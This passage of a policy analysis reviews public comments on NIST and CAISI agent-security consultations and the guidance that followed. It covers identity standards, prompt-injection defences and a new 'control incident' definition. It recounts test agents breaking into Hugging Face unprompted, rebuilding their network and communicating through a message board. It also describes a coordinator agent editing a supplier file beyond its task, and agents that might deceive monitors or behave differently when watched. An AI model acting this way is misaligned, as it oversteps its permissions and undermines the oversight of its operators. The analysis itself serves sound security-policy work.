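According to the Technology Policy Institute, the most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a parallel one. Amazon and Microsoft both took this view. One framework they meant is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A company that already uses the catalogue would get a supplement for agents instead of a second set of advice.

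Respondents agreed that existing frameworks should be extended, but differed on how much is missing. Mallah also wants extensions, but argues that the frameworks are based on the assumption that software is predictable, and don't specify whose instructions take priority among users, developers, agents and sub-agents. Filling those gaps would take far more than a few extra controls.

Many respondents also wanted to enforce rules outside the model with deterministic software, which always gives the same answer to the same input. Li and colleagues recommend this for actions with serious consequences, and the OpenID Foundation's group proposes a gateway much like the invoice team's. Hayum and colleagues cite research by Nasr and colleagues on 12 defences. The attack success rates originally reported for these defences were near zero, but attackers who adapted to them succeeded more than 90 percent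 of the time.

Respondents disagreed about how far AI can help with enforcement. The Frontier Model Forum wants fixed controls combined with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". Mallah writes that a fixed control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason", and would use AI monitors only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive people might also deceive another model.

That claim is too strong. A fixed control can't be persuaded, but it can still act on false data, as the payer's software did in the invoice fraud.

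### Voluntary guidance or legal duties?

Trade associations generally asked for voluntary guidance. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket regulatory approaches" could hold back useful AI without meaningfully improving security. Anthropic argued that detailed mandates could lock in today's designs before anyone knows which work best. Anthropic's concern is reasonable for multi-agent systems because researchers have tested few defences across different arrangements of agents.

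Mallah wants the federal government to require more, including incident reporting above a certain scale, a list of each system's components, and minimum security standards for agents the government buys. Mallah also wants officials to clarify that existing law already makes developers and deployers liable for harm.

Requiring companies to report incidents is easier to justify than requiring them to use particular designs. Companies have reasons to keep incidents quiet, and a reporting rule would leave them free to build agents as they choose. However, they would need to know which events to report, and they might have to reveal sensitive details about their defences.

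Hayum and colleagues suggest a compromise in which AI providers, under voluntary guidelines, would keep limited records of agents' activity for perhaps 30 days, with strict controls on access. Investigators could use these records to trace an attack without providers keeping the full content of every conversation.

NIST couldn't adopt most of Mallah's proposals by itself. Greenstadt and colleagues note that NIST "cannot mandate adoption", though it can turn a vague phrase such as "human in the loop" into testable practices. So Mallah directs several proposals at other authorities, including the Treasury and state attorneys general.

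Ignoring voluntary guidance can still have consequences. The Technology Policy Institute expects courts to use a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to adopt it too. If NIST recommended independent confirmation of every new bank account, and the invoice company skipped that check and paid a criminal, its insurer might refuse to cover the loss even though no law required the check.

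### Can a healthy agent cause a security incident?

CAISI's third class of risk includes harm caused by models that nobody has compromised. Anthropic argued that NIST's existing guidance has no category for an uncompromised agent that stays within its permissions and still causes harm. It gave the example of an agent that has no access to the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters, all of which it is allowed to read.

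Anthropic noted that the standard definition of a cybersecurity incident centres on events that occur "without lawful authority". An agent that reads files it is permitted to access arguably has that authority. NIST's guide to incident response gives seven examples of incidents, and each begins with an attacker. A 2024 draft of NIST's guidance on generative AI named misaligned goals as a risk, but NIST dropped that language from the final version.

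Anthropic asked NIST for shared terms to describe such failures. Mallah asked for much more, including long periods of covert observation to see whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. The Frontier Model Forum also worried about "rogue" actions, but described prompt injection as a core cause, which puts more emphasis on outside attackers.

Later events support including uncompromised agents. Four months after the comment period closed, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without any outside attacker directing them. But that attack isn't an example of the gap Anthropic described, because Hugging Face had never given the agents permission to enter. A better example is the earlier case of the coordinator that cleared its backlog by using its permission to edit the supplier file.

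A broader definition would also make the word "incident" harder to apply. If an agent deletes too many emails because it misread an ambiguous request, some people would call that a security failure and others a misunderstanding. Anthropic acknowledged that the right label often depends on what the user meant and what happened next. NIST could therefore define terms for comparing such cases without requiring companies to report all of them as breaches.

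### The burden on small developers

Complying with the same rule can take a much larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. If a standard costs $50,000 a year to meet, that is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales, but 10 percent for one with $500,000. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant technology company. According to the Technology Policy Institute, no other respondent raised this problem directly.

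Some proposals would reduce the burden by matching the controls to the risk. Mallah suggests that an internal research assistant with read-only access should face much lighter assessment than a team of agents that can make payments. Anthropic likewise said that the protection an agent needs depends on what it can reach. Matching controls to risk would help a small company whose agents do little, but not one whose few agents handle other people's money. That company might need security tools it can buy or share, since a criminal can steal as much through its agents as through a larger company's.

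### Who answers, and what do they want?

Anyone could comment, but writing a detailed answer takes time and expertise. The respondents listed in the Technology Policy Institute's index are mostly technology companies, trade associations, consultants, think tanks and research groups, though they also include organisations that use agents, such as JPMorgan Chase. Because respondents chose whether to comment, the share that supported a proposal can't show how popular it is among all companies.

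Many respondents recommended what they sell or promote. Okta, which sells identity software, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents tied to domains. The OpenID Foundation's group recommended OpenID Federation, one of the foundation's standards. *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, which exists to promote secure hardware environments.

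Anthropic has a commercial interest in the positions it took. It created MCP and donated it to the Linux Foundation, and it asked NIST to recognise standards from industry-backed bodies such as the one that now oversees MCP. Its agents also browse the web for users, and it objected to intermediaries that might block them or charge for access. Anthropic argued that open protocols are good for competition, which may well be true, but they also help its products connect to other companies' services.

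Non-profits and universities have interests too. The Future of Life Institute's mission is to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it has reason to emphasise severe risks. Greenstadt and colleagues, who represent researchers, asked NIST to invest significantly in research.

A recommendation that serves its author's interests can still be right, and it deserves more weight when competitors agree on it or when a respondent admits something inconvenient. The Frontier Model Forum called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness", and Anthropic wrote that no model will ever be perfectly robust. These are useful admissions from organisations close to the developers, but they also support the view that safety depends heavily on the environment an agent runs in, which puts more of the responsibility on the companies that deploy it.

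CAISI said it would publish comments on the RFI without redaction and told respondents to leave out confidential business information, so companies had good reason not to describe attacks on their agents. Anthropic said the attack methods in its filing came from its security research and testing, not from observed incidents. The filings are therefore better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how often attacks occur.

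Commercial interest will matter most if NIST has to choose between competing designs. The Technology Policy Institute argues that no single company can easily dictate the rules now, because the respondents work on many different parts of agent systems. But if NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, competitors would have to build their products around it. The company would keep that advantage even if the standard remained voluntary.

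## How have the answers shaped standards and guidance?

The comments have clearly influenced one US government project, on agent identity, which has not yet produced its main planned result, a practical guide. Other official guidance resembles what commenters asked for, but that is weak evidence of influence. Security agencies recommended least privilege long before anyone wrote to NIST about agents, and would probably have done so again without the comments. Better evidence would be an official statement that a document draws on the comments, or a difference between what an agency wrote before and after a consultation.

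### What NIST asked about agent identity

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST, builds examples of secure systems from commercially available products and explains how it built them. In February 2026 its staff proposed such a project for agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) and invited comments until 2 April. The comments would help the NCCoE decide whether to build a demonstration and what to put in it. CAISI's separate January request was meant to inform guidelines.

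After some general questions about how companies use agents, the paper turns to five subjects. For the invoice team, they come down to these questions:

- Identification: what must the payer's identity record, and should any of it change from task to task?
- Authentication: what counts as strong proof that the payer is the payer, and how should the company issue, update and revoke its keys?
- Authorisation: how can the company limit the coordinator to what it needs when nobody can fully predict what that will be?
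- Auditing: how can the company keep a log that nobody can secretly alter, and trace each payment to the person who authorised it?
- Prompt injection: what helps to prevent it, and what limits the damage afterwards?

Booth and colleagues asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combined answer. This authorisation question applies to the leak of the packaging supplier's price per box, and it can't be resolved by checking each figure separately.

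They proposed to build the demonstration from existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. Their list also includes OpenID Connect, which adds proof of identity to OAuth, and SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), which lets a company create, update and remove accounts across many systems. Another standard on the list, Next Generation Access Control, represents users, resources and permissions as one connected graph and can change permissions in response to events. A company could use it to narrow the payer's permissions as soon as the payer had read a suspicious document.

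Attribit ID's *The NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* criticises the plan for leaving out revocation. The criticism is partly fair, because none of the plan's five focus areas is about retiring an agent. But Booth and colleagues did ask how to revoke keys and listed SCIM as a way to revoke identities.

The larger gap is that no question directly covers how one agent should delegate to another, even within a company. The project would cover agents inside a company, such as the invoice team, and leave outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a supplier's agent, for a possible later stage. Its planned work on delegation ties agents to human users, and its list of standards does not include A2A. Respondents could still have raised delegation between agents under a general question about acting "on behalf of" somebody else.

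### What changed after 600 responses

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a conference talk by one of the paper's writers. According to its two writers, NIST's August blog post took its topics from those comments and from talks with companies. This is direct evidence that the comments influenced the post, though it doesn't show which comment led to which passage.

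The post covers delegation along a chain of agents much better than the February paper did. It adds Transaction Tokens to the standards discussed, because they could help ensure that authority narrows at each step. It also adds Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a token describe a specific action, such as paying one supplier up to $2,000, instead of a broad permission to make payments. It adds AuthZEN too, which gives programs a standard way to check with an outside policy service whether to allow an action. The invoice team's gateway could use it to check the company's rules.

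Guidance on human approval also changed. In February, Booth and colleagues asked how to link an agent's identity to a person's so that the person could authorise its actions. By August, NIST was warning that too many approval requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking. Criminals already exploit this habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. One possible remedy is for a person to approve a "flight plan" for the agent's actions instead of answering a prompt at every step.

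Much of the post would probably have been the same without the comments. For example, Spruce Systems (2026) asked that every agent have a unique identifier and its own set of capabilities, and the August post makes a similar recommendation. But the February paper had already proposed distinguishing agents' identities from people's, and Okta had asked CAISI for "first-class" agent identities in its own filing. Respondents who urged NIST to build on existing standards were also supporting a choice Booth and colleagues had already made.

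The bad practices that the post criticises don't include two subjects from February, prompt injection and tracking where data came from. These matter most for the invoice fraud, in which every agent had a genuine identity. One reader objected under the post that work can drift away from what somebody originally authorised even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. The post is only about identity, so the omission doesn't mean that the NCCoE has dropped either subject.

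### What the project has still to decide

In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series that began with the August post, where principles for durable agent design were announced as the next topic. The tenets were published as a blog post, which has less standing than a NIST standard or formal guideline.

The NCCoE has also released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It now publishes material and reviews feedback continuously instead of setting a deadline for each round. This suits a field that changes every few months, but it makes the influence of comments harder to trace, because outsiders may have no fixed draft to compare with a final version.

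The project page still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and describes the project as a potential one. The NCCoE has not yet released a draft project description. In February it ultimately aimed to produce a practice guide based on systems built in its own laboratories. By August it was planning a wider set of blog posts, web resources and NIST publications. The November conference summary still described the demonstration as planned.

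The project's choice of example will affect how much it helps teams of agents. Booth and colleagues suggested three: agents that help office staff with everyday tasks, agents that analyse security information, and agents that develop and deploy software. A single agent could manage a calendar, so the office example might never test delegation between agents. The software example could test delegation well if one agent wrote the code, another reviewed it and a third had permission to release it.

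### Why official documents now say "SI"

In 2026, US agencies began writing "super intelligence", or SI, where they had previously written "AI". The official use is much broader than the common meaning of superintelligence, which is a system far more capable than any human. The NCCoE page applies the term even to software that generates ordinary text and graphics.

The new label, "SI", doesn't change which systems count as agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) defines an agent system in nearly the same words as CAISI did in January, with "SI" in place of "AI". Four invoice agents running on an ordinary commercial model would therefore be SI agents.

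CAISI also has a new name, its third, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The August post on identity still used "AI", and the February paper kept its title on a project page that otherwise uses "SI", so anyone looking for official guidance has to search for both terms.

### Control overlays and the Standards Initiative

A control overlay selects and adapts controls from an existing catalogue for one kind of system. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue already includes a control that limits each account to the permissions it needs. An overlay for teams of agents could require every sub-agent to have its own account and prevent a parent agent from giving it wider permissions than the parent holds.

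In August 2025 NIST proposed separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems, which makes sense because some failures arise only when agents interact. The proposal came five months before CAISI's request, so NIST already planned to extend its existing frameworks when Amazon, Microsoft and others asked it to.

CAISI launched the broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. Both consultations were still open then, so the comments can't explain the launch, though they may affect the Initiative's work. A company can't comply with the Initiative itself, because it is a programme of work and sets no requirements.

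### Six agencies advise caution

The most restrictive official advice comes from six national cybersecurity agencies. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the guidance, which it wrote with the agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and with CISA and the NSA from the United States. Token Security's *CISA Releases Guidance to Help Organizations Secure Agentic AI* (2026) reported on 5 May that the guidance had come out the week before.

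The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise organisations to consider alternatives to agents, including stopping a repetitive task that has little value, which may be the safest option.

This advice covers teams of agents, because the agencies define an agent system as one or more agents and note that some systems can create sub-agents on their own. A company that follows the advice should consider what its agents can reach together. In the invoice team, the reader agent and the payer agent each have narrow access, but their combined access means a stranger's email can trigger a bank transfer.

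Taken literally, the advice rules out the invoice team as designed, because moving money is both risky and sensitive. The company could still have agents read and compare invoices, with an employee releasing every payment. That would have given someone a chance to stop the fraud, but an employee would again have to review about 100 payments a day.

The NCCoE takes a more permissive view. Its proposed example is agents that take security actions, which Booth and colleagues say carries an elevated risk because security data is sensitive. Parts of the US government are advising companies to avoid sensitive tasks while another part considers showing how to do one safely. Companies can reconcile the two positions by treating the joint guidance as the rule until they have tested protections for a particular task.

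The agencies strongly recommend fitting the risks of agents into an organisation's existing security model. Token Security, a vendor, therefore went too far when it concluded from their guidance that "the framework era is over". It argued that existing lists of AI threats were not written for agents that plan and act by themselves.

### When agents do what nobody told them to do

The October practices deal with agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker's help. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The ten practices are voluntary and divided into five stages. The table sets them beside what happened when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face.

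| Stage | Practices | Related event in the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready | Supposedly separate sandboxes could all reach one package service |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Staff who handled an outage in July did not know how significant an earlier sighting of a message board was |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; stop the activity | OpenAI cleared the message board without realising what it was |
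| Recover | Verify containment before restarting agents | The agents rebuilt their network within two days |
| Report | Work with affected parties; notify government; inform the public | Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible |

Several of the detailed recommendations concern groups of agents. Developers should limit communication between agents to the intended channels, and find and restrict any other route through which agents could communicate or persist, paying particular attention to ways of copying a model or running it unmonitored. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes.

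The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning a fresh environment that is discarded after use. This removes any messages or files that one agent might leave for the next. It is practical for tests, which can start from the same state each time, but harder for the invoice team, whose supplier file has to last for years and could carry a false account number from one task to the next.

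The main innovation is the definition of an "SI control incident", in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's policies or security measures, including unwritten ones. The agencies exclude actions that result from an attacker's prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, because they count these as instructed. They also define a near-miss as a case where such an incident was imminent or reasonably foreseeable but didn't happen.

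Oddly, the definition puts the same false entry in two different categories depending on what prompted it. When the invoice team's coordinator added an account number to the supplier file to clear its backlog, it caused a control incident, because nobody had told it to do so. If it had added the same number because a criminal requested it by email, the case would be a cyberattack. The company can't classify the incident until it knows where the instruction came from, so the coordinator's log would need to record the source of the change.

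This definition closely matches what Anthropic asked for in its answer to CAISI. NIST, NSA and CISA also quote the standard definition of a cybersecurity incident that Anthropic had discussed, and explain how theirs differs. A cybersecurity incident is defined by the system or information harmed, while a control incident is defined by the agent that causes it. An agent's unauthorised payments can therefore be control incidents even if nobody breaks into a computer.

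The match doesn't prove that the filing caused the definition. In their introduction, the agencies say that the practices draw on NIST's existing guidance on cybersecurity and incident response, and don't mention the comments. The Hugging Face attack, which came between the filing and the practices, probably did more than the filing to create demand for a definition, while Anthropic and others may have helped shape the wording.

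### Do the practices neglect victims?

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article, that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". However, one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and the agencies also recommend setting up channels through which outsiders can report incidents.

But the practices depend on the organisation that runs the agents. A victim can use a reporting channel only if it knows whose agents attacked it, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the July attack until four days after Hugging Face announced it. The practices are also voluntary, so they give a victim no right to demand evidence, repairs or compensation.

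Guidance for potential victims would have to start from what they can observe. It might explain how to recognise an attack by agents, what evidence to preserve, and whom to contact when the operator is unknown. A central contact point that could pass a victim's report to every large AI developer would help victims who can't identify the operator, and might have shortened the four days in July.

### How much can the comments explain?

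NIST acknowledges the comments in the identity project. Elsewhere, the only evidence that the comments had influence is that the documents resemble them. The table compares these similarities with reasons to think the documents would have been similar anyway.

| Document or programme | Resemblance to the comments | Reason to expect it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| August post on identity | Separate identities, narrow permissions and existing standards | The February paper already favoured all three |
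| Control overlays | Respondents asked NIST to extend SP 800-53 | NIST had proposed the overlays in 2025 |
| Agent Standards Initiative | Respondents asked for open standards | CAISI launched it before either consultation closed |
| Joint guidance of six agencies | Respondents wanted limits on what agents can reach | NIST was not among its authors, and the UK agency had published similar advice in December 2025 |
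| October practices | Anthropic asked for terms to describe harm by uncompromised agents | The Hugging Face attack made the need obvious |

The comments may have mattered most in ways the table can't show, for instance by persuading officials to keep a plan they already had. Support from 600 respondents makes a choice easier to defend inside an agency. Measuring this influence would require the agencies' internal drafts from before and after each consultation.

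### Who has to follow any of it?

None of these US documents binds a private company by itself, and the joint guidance is advisory in every country that signed it. The overlays could come closest to an obligation, because US federal agencies already have to choose security controls from SP 800-53. An agency could require an overlay for its own AI agents and write it into supplier contracts.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a complete *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* and invited feedback on it, whereas the NCCoE started with open questions. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, and to keep people meaningfully accountable for what the agent does. Starting with a full text gives respondents something specific to criticise and lets outsiders compare later versions with the first. The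 NCCoE's respondents had less specific material to assess, but more freedom to change the direction of the work.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, though it has no separate rules for agents. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, those systems will have to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the system behaves. European standards bodies are responsible for turning such general duties into technical detail. The resulting standards are voluntary, but a company that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to meet the duties it covers.

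The Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy, but not paying suppliers' invoices. The invoice team would therefore probably fall outside these duties, even though a single hijacked agent could cost the company a lot of money.
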